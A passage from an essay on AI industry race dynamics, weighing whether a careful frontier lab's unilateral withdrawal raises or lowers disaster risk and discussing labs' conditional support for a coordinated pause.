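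The reply also assumes that a refusal has no effect on anyone else. A company that publicly withholds a model because it failed a test may make it harder for a rival to release a similar one, and may give a regulator a reason to act. Even if a rival releases one a few months later, the delay gives defenders some time to repair their systems. On the other hand, if the company that refuses is the most careful of the three, its withdrawal could make disaster more likely by leaving only less careful companies. In the commenter's model, if the careful company had a 40% chance of making its system safe and the others only 10%, the risk of disaster would be 79.4% with all three and 86.4% without the careful one.

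That last result is the best argument for a careful company to keep going, but it depends on the company being much safer than its rivals. Each company probably believes that about itself. If the chance were 15% instead of 40%, the company's withdrawal would still reduce the risk slightly. A company that relies on this argument needs strong evidence that it is safer, preferably from outside the company.

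Since stopping together achieves far more than stopping alone, a company might reasonably promise to stop if the others do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. All three make their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The institute objects that none has committed to moving first, and that the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The first objection is weaker, because no company can solve the problem alone. But unless the companies define the conditions, nobody can tell whether they have been met, and each company can keep waiting for the others.
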